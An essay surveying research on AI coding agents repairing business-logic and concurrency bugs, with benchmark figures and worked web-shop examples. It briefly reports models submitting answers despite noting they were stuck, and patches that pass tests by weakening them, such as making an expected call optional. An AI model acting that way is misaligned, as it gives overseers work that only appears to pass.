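The web shop's refund fault needs a one-line fix, and a coding agent would have little trouble finding the line. Knowing how much the shop should refund is harder, because the refund code doesn't state the rule. If the rule is in another file or a public standard, a model can find it by reading more or reasoning better. Otherwise it has to ask someone or guess. In an April 2026 experiment, four leading models asked about only 24% to 36% of the facts missing from their programming tasks.

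### Two patches that pass the same test

Suppose the shop takes €20 off any order of €100 or more. A customer buys a €100 jacket, pays €80 and returns it, and the shop refunds €100. The faulty line is:

```
refund = item.price
```

The shop's test for this order expects a refund of €80. Both of these patches pass it:

```
# Patch A: give each item its share of the discount
refund = item.price - order.discount * item.price / order.subtotal

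# Patch B: charge the customer the normal price for what they keep
refund = order.paid - price_after_discount(order.subtotal - item.price)
```

For the jacket alone, patch A gives 100 − 20 × 100/100 = 80, and patch B gives 80 − 0 = 80. Now suppose another customer buys the jacket with a €25 scarf. The items come to €125, and the customer pays €105. No test covers this order, and the patches disagree about it:

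| Item returned | Refund with patch A | Refund with patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | €84 | €80 |
| Scarf | €21 | €25 |

With patch B, a customer who keeps only the scarf pays the full €25, because a €25 order doesn't qualify for the discount.

Ordinary reasoning can rule out some wrong patches. A patch that subtracts the whole €20 from whichever item is returned also passes the test, but a customer who returned the jacket and then the scarf would get back only €85 of the €105. Patches A and B both return the full €105 in that case if the shop updates the order after each return, and either could be a sensible policy.

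A model could easily write a test with the jacket and the scarf, but it wouldn't know whether to expect €84 or €80. That depends on the shop's rule, which may be in the terms of sale, in consumer law or in the memory of whoever handles returns.

The original fault is also easy to miss. The refund code raises no error, and €100 is a normal refund, so nobody will look for the fault until someone notices the wrong amount. Agents miss most of the bugs that maintainers later fix. *PROBE* (2026) had agents audit whole repositories. Given a plain request, they found under 1% of those bugs. In a harness built for the job, the best of ten models found 20.8%. The agents also found other real bugs. The figures cover bugs of every kind, so they don't show whether business-logic faults are harder to notice than others.

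### Where the missing rule might be

Whether a model can repair the refund fault without help depends on where the rule is:

| Where the rule is | Example for the shop | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the repository | The code for cancelling part of an order already shares out discounts by price | Find that code and follow it |
| In convention or a public standard | A shop shouldn't refund more than the customer paid | Apply general knowledge |
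| Nowhere the model can see | The owner decided last spring to charge the normal price for what the customer keeps | Ask someone |

Better reading can solve only the first two cases. It cannot reveal the owner's decision, so a model that picks the right patch without that information does so by luck.

The information available to a model depends on the set-up. An agent can open files that a one-shot model isn't given, but neither can read a policy on the company's internal website until someone provides access. Existing code can also mislead a model. For example, a shop's cancellation code might follow a policy that the shop has since dropped.

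### Facts in another file or in the project's history

*PATCH* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which the missing fact was in another file. A Java function passed `md5`, which held raw bytes, to `setMd5sum`, which needed text. Such prompts gave ChatGPT-era models only the faulty function, and the model in this example guessed that the programmer had meant a different variable, `md5hex`. The definition of `setMd5sum` would have shown that the type was wrong.

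A missing business rule leads a model to the same kind of guess as a missing technical fact. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined how often missing information stops a repair, using 200 regression bugs from Java and Python projects. Regression bugs appear when a change breaks something that used to work. GPT-4o received the faulty function and the failing tests, and it could revise its patch after seeing new test results. It correctly fixed 24 bugs. When the prompt also included the change that caused the bug and the programmer's message describing that change, it fixed 39.

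Two of the researchers then sorted 59 of the remaining failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 44% | The model misidentified the root cause |
| Weak tests | 24% | The patch passed the tests but was wrong |
| Unreachable fix | 20% | The fix needed facts that were in neither the prompt nor the error message |
| Over-repair | 12% | The model also changed code that was correct |

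The shares are approximate, since 20% is only 12 bugs. In one of those 12, GPT-4o identified that a function had to treat certain fixed values differently, but not which part of the project already handled them. It invented two classes, `EnumGetExecutor` and `StaticFieldGetExecutor`, and nearly all of its 50 attempts failed to compile. An agent could have searched the rest of the repository for everything GPT-4o needed, so the 20% partly reflects what the researchers put in the prompt.

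Providing more files would not necessarily have prevented the wrong diagnoses. In one case, a test was named `leftInputUnclosed`, and GPT-4o edited the line that closed the program's input, but the fault was in the line that closed its output.

A project's history can reveal a rule that the current code leaves out. Ho and colleagues give an example from Traccar, a GPS tracking platform. A programmer had added code that read a vehicle's direction from four bits, which can hold 16 values, though the feature was designed for eight directions, 45° apart. The extra values produced bearings of 360° or more. GPT-4o never found a patch that passed without the project's history, but when given the history, it limited the code to eight directions.

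Zhang and colleagues also used programmers' messages to tell a model what the code was meant to do, but they took them from the commits that fixed the bugs. Someone repairing a new bug wouldn't have such a message yet. Ho and colleagues' test is more realistic because the message they used already exists when the bug appears.

### Rules that anyone can look up

GPT-4o also broke rules that are public. Another of the regression bugs came from a library that reads ZIP files. To prevent an error, a programmer had made the library skip any entry with a recorded size of zero. The ZIP specification allows a recorded size of zero if the real size comes later in the file, so the library skipped valid entries and read only one of six.

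The developers kept the check but made an exception for entries that give their size later. GPT-4o had the history and correctly identified the check as the cause, but it removed the check. Its patch passed the tests but lost the protection the check provided. The specification that explains the exception is public, so a more careful model could have written the developers' fix.

Newer models do better with public rules, even when a rule leaves room for judgement. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, published results for 21 small tasks in one application. In one task, inspired by the EU's data protection law (GDPR), models had to erase a user's account without a clear limit on what to erase. They passed in 8 of 24 runs, and the task cleanly separated the leading models from the others. The strongest models could evidently infer enough of what was required.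 Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) across all 21 tasks.

### Bugs in Microsoft's business software

The most direct evidence on business-logic faults comes from *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026), a collection of 101 bugs from Business Central, a Microsoft product that small and medium-sized companies use for accounting, stock and sales. Some come from a public repository and others from a private one whose fixes models are less likely to have seen. Most of the bugs are in a single application with more than two million lines of code. The fixes are small, with a median of one file and nine lines.

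Each agent tried every bug five times:

| Agent and model | Average share solved | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% | 50.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2-Codex | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-4.1 | 16.6% | 5.0% |

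Claude Code solved 49.5% of the bugs in all five runs. If every bug had the same 68.5% chance of being solved in each run, that figure would have been only about 15%. The bugs therefore divide fairly sharply into those it could repair reliably and those it usually couldn't.

The scores come from slightly different versions of the benchmark, so small differences between models may mean little. Progress since then looks slow, at least up to June 2026. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 averages 67.9% on the benchmark's leaderboard, Microsoft's *Bug Fixing*, with 54.5% of bugs solved in all five runs.

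Short fixes were easier, as they are elsewhere. With GitHub Copilot, Opus 4.6 solved 78.5% of bugs whose gold patch changed ten lines or fewer and about 50% of the rest. It solved 70% of bugs with a one-file fix and 43% of the 19 whose fix changed more than one file. It still failed on more than a fifth of the bugs that needed ten lines or fewer.

### How often the business logic was wrong

Sun and Hansen examined all 176 failed runs by Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, which came from 50 of the bugs:

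| How the run failed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 4 | 2% |
| Patch did not build | 10 | 6% |
| Changed none of the right files | 52 | 30% |
| Right file, wrong place | 32 | 18% |
| Right place, wrong fix | 78 | 44% |

They then read the 78 wrong fixes, which involved 22 bugs. In 36 runs, the fix missed something, such as an unusual case or a validation step. In 34 runs, covering ten bugs, the business logic was wrong, such as an incorrect condition or calculation. The other eight misused the programming language or its built-in functions.

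Incorrect business logic accounts for 34 of the 176 failures, or 19%. That is a modest share for business software, and probably an underestimate. A model that misunderstands how a company values its stock may edit the wrong file or miss an exception to the rule, and Sun and Hansen would have counted those failures under other categories.

For four of the ten bugs, all five runs found the right code but got the logic wrong. On one of these bugs, the model wrote the same wrong patch in every run, which suggests a consistent misunderstanding. On two others, it wrote five different wrong patches, which looks more like guessing.

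These failures are weak evidence about rules that nobody wrote down, because Sun and Hansen left out bug reports that didn't contain enough information for a repair. In most of the ten bugs, the model could presumably have found or inferred the rule. Sun and Hansen suggest helping the model find related code, which would help when the rule is already in the repository.

### Other reasons for the low scores

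As of February 2026, the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 68.5% on *BC-Bench*, even though most fixes in both benchmarks are small. Business rules may explain some of the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

One possible factor is the programming language. Business Central uses AL, a language designed only for that product. Sun and Hansen's search of GitHub found 338 AL repositories under a common open-source licence, compared with about 2.4 million for Python. Microsoft's project home page, *BC Bench*, also notes that models have few public examples of AL to learn from. Models could nevertheless write AL, as only 18 of the 176 failed runs involved a patch that didn't build or an obvious misuse of the language. Unfamiliarity with AL could still have made the existing code harder for them to search and understand.

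The agents also couldn't compile their patches or run any tests by default, as agents on SWE-bench Verified usually can. Microsoft measured part of this handicap by giving Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot a set of AL development tools, including a compiler:

| Tools | Average share solved | Solved in all five runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 45.5% | 478 seconds |
| AL tools | 71.3% | 54.5% | 571 seconds |

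The tools made the agent noticeably more reliable, but it still failed in more than a quarter of its runs. A compiler can reject invalid code but can't check whether a valid calculation follows the company's policy.

Two thirds of the bug reports included screenshots. Opus 4.6 solved 77% of the bugs with six or more images but only 57% of those with none. Reports with more images also had more text, and Sun and Hansen think the extra text is the more likely reason for the higher score. A longer report may include more of the business rule. They didn't test this directly, though, and when they clarified some reports and made other small changes in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose only from 58.4% to 59.8%.

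Results from another commercial product suggest that business software isn't always hard for models to change. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, uses paid freelance jobs from Expensify, which makes expense-claim software. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on the benchmark's "Diamond" set of coding tasks, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). On *BC-Bench*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 55.8%. Freelancers who are new to a product need a description they can work from, so the Expensify tasks probably state most of the rules that matter.

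### Asking for a rule that nobody wrote down

If the rule is nowhere the model can access, the model has to detect that something is missing and request it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 150 programming tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, for example by leaving out the value to use when an operation fails or by including two requirements that contradict each other.

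Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, which gave an answer only if the question was about one of the missing facts. On the programming tasks, the models did far worse when they had to decide what to ask:

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
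| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed, but an agent needed every missing fact to pass, which makes the fall very steep. Suppose an agent has an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four facts. It will ask about all four in only 1.5% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 4% of the time. The last column is therefore a better guide to how well the models ask questions, and the results there are still poor.

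The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and based their solutions on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

Many gaps became visible only after work began. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. Similarly, in the refund fault, the customer's complaint about the jacket seems complete until someone thinks about an order with two items and has to ask how to split a discount.

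Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by rewarding questions that uncovered a missing fact and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. Its questions improved, and it solved more of the tasks it hadn't seen in training. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, so it had learned more than which facts are usually missing from database requests.

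Telling an agent to ask about missing details also seems to help a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. They told the agents to clarify important details with a simulated client before writing any code. Their example of such a detail is which cancellations qualify for a refund. The tasks were to build new software from an incomplete request, so they are only indirect evidence about repair.

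They ran two of the models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap for both models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that could ask questions, completed 67% of the tasks.

These agents did much better than those in the April experiment, but the models were newer and the conditions easier. The simulated client answered broad questions, which the simulated colleague had dismissed as irrelevant. The missing details also included how to start the program and what its output should look like. Software that got those wrong would fail the tests even if it followed every business rule. The rise from 6% to 49% therefore overstates what the agents gained from learning the client's rules.

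Agents that could explain a rule didn't always implement it correctly. Li and colleagues questioned each agent about 512 requirements in a separate session and compared its answers with its software. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the rule correctly but its program failed the tests for it.

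## Asynchronous faults and the order of events

The web shop sells its last lamp twice only when two orders overlap. Each line of the purchase code looks reasonable, and a test that places one order at a time will always pass. Models can still repair many timing faults once a tool has exposed them. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated system at Uber patched 224 of 404 such faults (55%), all in code that uses threads. There seem to be no comparable measurements for code that runs on an event loop, as most JavaScript does.

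### Threads and event loops

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a computer can run alongside others in the same program. Threads share memory, and the operating system can pause one at almost any moment to let another run.

An event loop runs many tasks on one thread by switching between them. In Python and JavaScript, programmers mark a function as `async` and write `await` before an operation that may take time, such as a card payment. The task can pause there while the loop runs other tasks. No other task on that loop can run until the current one pauses or finishes.

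Overlapping operations can go wrong in several ways:

- **Race condition:** the result depends on which operation happens first, as in the double sale.
- **Data race:** two threads use the same piece of memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing in the program forces an order between them.
- **Deadlock:** operations wait for each other forever. One order might lock the lamp and wait for the shirt while another locks the shirt and waits for the lamp.
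- **Missing await:** the program doesn't wait for an operation to finish. A JavaScript shop could ship the lamp before it knew whether the payment had worked. In Python, calling an `async` function without `await` doesn't even start it, so the customer would pay nothing.

### Selling the last lamp twice

Suppose the shop runs on one Python event loop and keeps its stock in memory:

```
async def buy(item, card):
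    left = stock[item]              # read
    if left < 1:
        raise SoldOut()
    await charge(card)              # about 2 seconds
    await save_order(item, card)    # about 20 milliseconds
    stock[item] = left - 1          # write
```

One lamp is left. Ana orders it, and Ben orders it half a second later:

| Time | Ana's request | Ben's request | Lamps in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Reads 1, starts payment | | 1 |
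| 0.50 s | Waits | Reads 1, starts payment | 1 |
| 2.00 s | Payment succeeds, starts saving | Waits | 1 |
| 2.02 s | Writes 1 − 1 = 0 | Waits | 0 |
| 2.50 s | | Payment succeeds, starts saving | 0 |
| 2.52 s | | Writes 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Ben's request subtracts from the stock count of 1 that it read two seconds earlier, although the count is now 0. Both customers pay, no error appears, and the final count of 0 looks normal. The shop discovers the problem when someone tries to pack the second lamp.

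A tempting patch moves the stock check to after the payment:

```
async def buy(item, card):
    await charge(card)
    left = stock[item]
    if left < 1:
        await refund(card)
        raise SoldOut()
    await save_order(item, card)
    stock[item] = left - 1
```

This works for Ana and Ben. His payment finishes after her request has set the stock to 0, so he gets a refund. But the task can still pause between the read and the write, while it saves the order. If two payments finish within 20 milliseconds of each other, the shop sells the lamp twice. The patch shortens the gap between the read and the write about a hundredfold, which makes the fault rarer and harder to catch.

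A patch that works reserves the lamp before the first pause:

```
async def buy(item, card):
    if stock[item] < 1:
        raise SoldOut()
    stock[item] -= 1                # reserve the lamp
    try:
        await charge(card)
    except BaseException:
        stock[item] += 1            # no payment, so release it
        raise
    await save_order(item, card)
```

There is no `await` between the check and the subtraction, so no other order can run between them. The code catches `BaseException` because the server may cancel Ben's task if he closes his browser during the payment. The more usual `except Exception` doesn't catch a cancellation in current versions of Python, so with it the lamp would stay reserved with no buyer.

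This patch is correct only if the shop runs on a single event loop. In a threaded shop, another thread could run between the check and the subtraction, so the code would need a lock, which lets only one thread at a time run the lines it guards. If the shop ran several copies of its server, the database would have to check and subtract in one operation. The function doesn't show which of these applies. A lock around the whole purchase would also stop the double sale, but every buyer would wait for the previous buyer's payment, and the shop could take only about 30 orders a minute.

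### Why a passing test proves so little

Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways:

```
20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756
```

An event loop allows far fewer orders, because it can switch only at a pause. Two awaits divide a task into three uninterrupted blocks, so two such tasks can interleave in only 20 ways:

```
6! / (3! × 3!) = 20
```

In 18 of these 20 orders, the original purchase code lets both requests read the stock before either one updates it. The tempting patch reduces that number to 12, and the working patch reduces it to zero. A tool could easily try all 20 orders, but trying every order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Ten overlapping purchases can interleave in about 4 × 10²⁴ ways.

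The orders aren't equally likely, so a fault that many orders could trigger may still appear very rarely. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Runs that fail | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
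| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

An ordinary test that passes once therefore shows only that the program worked for the order of events in that run. Even a thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a shop with a thousand overlapping purchases a day would have about three failures a day.

Running a test more times doesn't help if it can never produce the order of events that triggers the bug. Chen and Li (2026) explain in *AegisAsync* that a Python task pauses at an `await` only when the operation can't finish immediately. In tests, programmers often replace the bank and the database with stand-ins that respond instantly. Each purchase would then run from start to finish without a pause, and the faulty code would pass every time, even if the test started both purchases together.

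In JavaScript, `await` always pauses, so the same test would catch the fault. *A Design Space Exploration of Async/Await* (2026) compared how seven languages and runtimes ran a short program called in three simple ways, and no two behaved the same in all three. A model that has learned how `await` works in one language can easily get the order of events wrong in another.

### Why the source code misleads

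A program's operations can run in many orders, but its text lists them in only one. In the lamp fault, Ben's run of the first line conflicts with Ana's run of the last. Each line appears only once in the file, and nothing in the function shows that two requests can be partway through it at once. A reader has to imagine a second run of the same code and work out what it could change at each pause.

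The interacting lines are often much further apart. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that sometimes failed because an expected call to the function `UpdateInfo` had not happened. The call was at the end of a chain through several files, and the program made it in the background without waiting for it, so the test sometimes ended first. The error message did not show where the call should have come from, and the name of the function that launched it, `ValidateIdentity`, did not suggest a connection to `UpdateInfo`.

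### Ways to expose a timing fault

A *race detector* monitors a program's memory accesses as the program runs. It reports two operations if they touch the same data, at least one changes it, and nothing forces one to happen before the other. It can flag a data race even when the program gives the right answer, so it reveals more than a pass-or-fail test.

It can still miss the lamp fault. Suppose a threaded version of the shop locks the stock while reading it, unlocks it, and locks it again to write. No two threads use the stock at the same moment, so there is no data race, but both orders can still read a stock of 1. This is an *atomicity violation*, in which something interrupts a group of steps that should run as a unit. *Fast Atomicity Monitoring* (2026) notes that such faults can occur in programs with no data races.

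In *controlled scheduling*, a testing tool, instead of the operating system, selects which thread runs next at each important step. The tool can also replay the exact order that caused a failure. Most such tools select threads at random or work through the possible orders systematically, without information about which choices matter.

In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code and a record of which threads used which variables, guessed at a fault, and listed a few events that had to happen in a certain order. A scheduler then tried to enforce that order.

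One of their examples, from the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, closely resembles the lamp fault. A thread calculated that no compiled code was left, then paused. During the pause, another thread added new code and set a flag to "true". The first thread then set the flag to "false" based on its old calculation, so the engine skipped a safety check and crashed. The model's first plan produced the outdated write but no crash, because the second thread corrected the flag before using it. The model then added the two missing events, and the next plan crashed the program.

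On 52 programs with one known bug each, the system exposed 48, compared with 47 for the best conventional tool. It needed no more than about 100 controlled runs for any of them, while the conventional tools sometimes needed thousands. However, the model's reasoning made the system hundreds of times slower overall. On 75 larger test programs containing 1,500 planted bugs, it exposed 769, and the best conventional tool exposed 731.

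These results show that a 2026 model can reason usefully about the order of events, but they don't measure repair. The system also looks only for crashes, failed checks and hangs. Zhang and colleagues exclude silent wrong results, so the system would not look for the lamp fault unless someone added a check that the shop never sells more lamps than it has in stock.

### Repairing threaded Java programs

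The most detailed repair experiment tests ConFixAgent, a system for Java programs that Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, built to show a model only the code that could be involved in a timing fault. It works as follows:

1. A checker called Java PathFinder runs the program under different thread orders until one causes an error.
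2. A second tool analyses the code without running it and builds a *happens-before graph*. Each point in the graph is a read or a write, and an arrow from one to another means that the program's structure forces the first to happen before the second.
3. The tool looks for pairs of operations in different threads that use the same data, where at least one is a write and no path of arrows connects them. It keeps the functions that contain them.
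4. It also keeps functions that start or stop threads, functions that might deadlock, and everything that calls any of these. It discards the rest.
5. The model receives the remaining code and the error report, and writes a patch. If the checker finds another failure, the model tries again, up to five attempts in all.

In a threaded version of the shop, the tool would keep the purchase function and the code that starts a thread for each order, and discard the code that lays out the product page. It ignores locks when identifying code that can run concurrently, because a badly placed lock may itself be the fault.

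The benchmark has 43 bugs, mostly in tiny programs. Of the 33 programs with bugs other than deadlocks, 29 have fewer than 500 lines. Using GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, ConFixAgent correctly fixed 29 of those 33 bugs, compared with 22 and 21 for two older tools that don't use language models.

It fixed only four of the ten deadlocks. Three of the ten were circular waits, in which threads hold locks that other threads need, and it fixed all three. In the other seven, threads were waiting for a signal that never arrived, and it fixed one. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because the locks in a circular wait are all visible in the code, whereas a missing signal has to be inferred from what should have happened.

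Li, Yi and colleagues also measured how much each round of trimming helped. The figures are averages over five runs on all 43 bugs:

| Code shown to GPT-4 Turbo | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 62% |
| Comments removed | 65% |
| Code that the program never calls also removed | 70% |
| Code irrelevant to timing also removed | 76% |
| Remaining irrelevant code removed by hand | 79% |

Analysing the order of events accounted for 6 of the 14 percentage points gained, or two to three of the 43 bugs. The other 8 points came from simpler trimming that would shorten the prompt for any kind of bug.

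SWE-agent, a general coding agent, fixed only 40% of the same bugs with the same model. Part of this low score may reflect its instructions rather than a difficulty with timing. ConFixAgent's success rate also fell to 40% when the researchers gave it the whole program and replaced its detailed instructions with a short request to find and fix any concurrency bugs.

Error reports helped much less with timing faults than with ordinary faults inside a single function, which is further evidence that timing faults are different. Without the error report in its prompt, ConFixAgent still fixed 76% of the bugs, nearly the same share as with it. An error report from a timing fault shows where the program failed, but usually not the order of events that led there.

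The researchers tested each patch with 100 runs under random thread orders and then checked it by hand. Of the patches that the checker had accepted, 5.4% were wrong. In most of these, the model had changed what the program was meant to do, and in the rest, the checker had failed to trigger the remaining bug.

### Data races at Uber

Behrang and colleagues built Dr.Fix, a system that repairs data races in Uber's codebase of about 100 million lines of Go. Go programs run many *goroutines*, which are lightweight threads. Uber's engineers took an average of 11 days to close a data race report.

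Dr.Fix starts with a report from Go's built-in race detector, which lists the two conflicting operations and the calls that led to them. It gives the model the code from one of three places: the conflicting lines, the test that exposed the race, or the last function that both goroutines shared. It then searches 272 races that Uber's experts had fixed for a similar one and adds that example to the prompt. After the model writes a patch, Dr.Fix runs the affected tests 1,000 times with the race detector on.

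Many of the fixes are very small. In one common fault, a function and a goroutine it starts both store their errors in the same variable. Changing `=` to `:=` on one line gives the goroutine its own variable and removes the race. The edit is as easy as changing `>` to `>=`, but a model has to recognise that two nearby lines can run at the same time.

Over 18 months, engineers accepted 193 of the 224 patches, covering 48% of the original 404 races. They rejected a few patches because they were wrong, even though they had passed all the test runs.

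The researchers also tried different versions of the system on 403 older races. These figures count patches that passed the tests, without a review by engineers:

| Model and help | Races patched |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no past fixes | 47% |
| GPT-4o, past fix with similar text | 50% |
| GPT-4o, past fix with similar use of goroutines and shared data | 66% |
| o1-preview, past fix with similar use of goroutines and shared data | 73% |

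To find better matches, Dr.Fix removed most of the business code from each example and kept the parts that start goroutines, wait for them or use the shared data. A booking function may have the same race as a map function, yet have nothing in common with the timing of other booking code.

The newer model, o1-preview, also fixed a harder race, which could occur only if a deadline expired. The function normally waited for a goroutine to finish before reading its result. If the deadline expired first, the function stopped waiting and could read the error variable while the goroutine was still writing to it. GPT-4o failed to fix this race, but o1-preview fixed it by having the goroutine send its error as a message.

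Behrang and colleagues examined 138 races that Dr.Fix had not repaired. Many were hard for reasons other than timing. In 29 cases the engineers' own fixes changed more than two files, which the system could not do, and in 21 they changed the business logic. In another 27, the engineers had reduced or removed the overlap between operations, which the researchers had told the system not to do. Only five were difficult even for experts.

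These results are better than we would expect if models were especially weak at timing. But the race detector had already found the fault and named both conflicting lines, information that a customer's complaint about a lamp sold twice would not include.

### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others, though the code hasn't changed. The cause may be a timing fault in the program or a mistake in the test. FlakyGuard, another Uber system, repairs flaky tests by changing only the test code.

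Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests. It first ran each test up to 1,000 times and, if the test never failed, ran the whole group it belonged to another 1,000 times. This reproduced failures in 798 tests. The other 317 had failed for someone at Uber, but FlakyGuard couldn't make them fail again, as the run calculation predicts for rare failures. It produced a passing fix for 380 of the 798, and engineers accepted 197. Of the accepted fixes, 72 dealt with the order in which goroutines ran. Most of the others addressed different causes, such as clocks or collections with no fixed order.

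A repair can hide a fault, as happened with the test that sometimes missed the background call to `UpdateInfo`. When the prompt contained only the test, the model made the call optional in the test. The test then passed every time, but it would also have passed if the program had never made the call. When the prompt also included the program's code, the model made the test wait for the background work to finish.

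Engineers sometimes accept a fix that makes the bad order unlikely but still possible. In one test, a one-millisecond timer could go off before the test finished, and FlakyGuard lengthened it to 200 milliseconds. That may be good enough for a test, but the same kind of repair in the shop's purchase code would be another version of the tempting patch.

### Writing concurrent code

Results on writing new code give indirect evidence about newer models. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models write small Java programs for 115 tasks adapted from a concurrency textbook. Java PathFinder then searched the possible thread orders, within limits on time and depth, and a program passed only if the search found no error.

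| Model | Correct on the first attempt | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% |

Most failures were not clearly about timing. The checker reported six data races and two deadlocks among GPT-5's 115 first attempts. It also reported seven unhandled errors, some of which could have come from the order of events. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 passing programs from all the models by hand and found that nine were wrong.

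A model that can write a correct shared counter from a clear description may still fail to notice that someone else's purchase function needs one. In these tasks, the model is told that several threads will run, which is often what a programmer has overlooked when a timing fault occurs.

### What is missing for event loops

Research on event-loop faults mostly concerns finding them. *A Study of Concurrency Bugs and Advanced Development Support for Actor-based Programs* (2017) reviewed earlier collections of JavaScript bugs and concluded that a common cause was two events interleaving in an unexpected order. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025) describes three tools for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. NRace looks for conflicting operations that can run in either order, and Node.fz shuffles the order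 of events to provoke failures. NodeAV searches for suspicious patterns, including the one in Ben's request, where a read is followed by another event's write and then by a write based on the first read.

Chen and Li's AegisAsync analyses Python code without running it. The researchers ran it on 2,500 published packages and confirmed 457 faults among its 910 warnings. Many involved problems such as an operation with no time limit or code that ignored a cancellation, rather than two tasks competing for the same data. None of these projects used a language model to repair the faults it found.

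The claim that models struggle with asynchronous faults therefore has only limited direct support, all of it for threads. That support comes mainly from 43 mostly small Java programs and one company's Go code, with models from 2024 and early 2025. Neither experiment compared timing faults with ordinary faults of the same size, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from timing. For event loops, the claim rests on the reasoning about hidden orders and weak tests. Event loops allow fewer possible orders, which could even make their faults easier to repair than those in threaded code.

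General bug collections may also contain too few event-loop faults to measure. In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 projects written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. Only 21 (3.3%) mainly involved asynchronous operations or events, including missing awaits and handlers that ran in the wrong order. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 TypeScript bugs would contain about 17 such faults before its builders removed those with unreliable tests.

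## What extra context adds

A model gains most from seeing the file that contains the fault. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 3.6% of the tasks when given only the bug reports, and 56.2% with the faulty files in the prompt. The best of 59 other combinations of files, functions and lines reached 63.4%. Past fixes, maps of the code and project documents can each help with some of the remaining bugs, but badly chosen context can lower the success rate.

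### The fact that each kind supplies

Context helps when the patch depends on a fact that the model would otherwise have to guess:

| Context | Fact it can supply | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing function, class or file | Names, types and imports that the patch can use | The order record has a field called `discount` |
| Past fixes | How the project usually repairs such a fault | An earlier patch that made the gift-card code work in cents |
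| Map of symbols and dependencies | Where a name comes from and what uses it | `checkout.py` takes its prices from `catalogue.py` |
| Project documents | What the code is supposed to do | The terms of sale explain how to split a discount |
| Project history | What changed before the fault appeared | The commit that switched the catalogue to cents |

*Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair* (Ehsani, Parra and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Luigi, a Python tool for running batches of jobs. The fix was to set `record_task_history` to false. Llama 3.3 first had the faulty function and the evidence about the bug, but not the class that defines this setting. Without the setting's name, it made up a variable called `self._config`. Once the prompt included the class, it wrote the correct fix.

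### Whole files, past fixes and feedback

Nashid and colleagues used BIRCH, their platform for single-prompt repair, to vary the context that o4-mini received for the 372 multi-hunk Java bugs. The prompts again gave the fault's location, and the costs are for all 372 bugs:

| Context | Passed all tests | Compiled but failed tests | Did not compile | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosing function | 100 (26.9%) | 57 | 215 | $3.30 |
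| Enclosing class | 88 (23.7%) | 146 | 138 | $35.47 |
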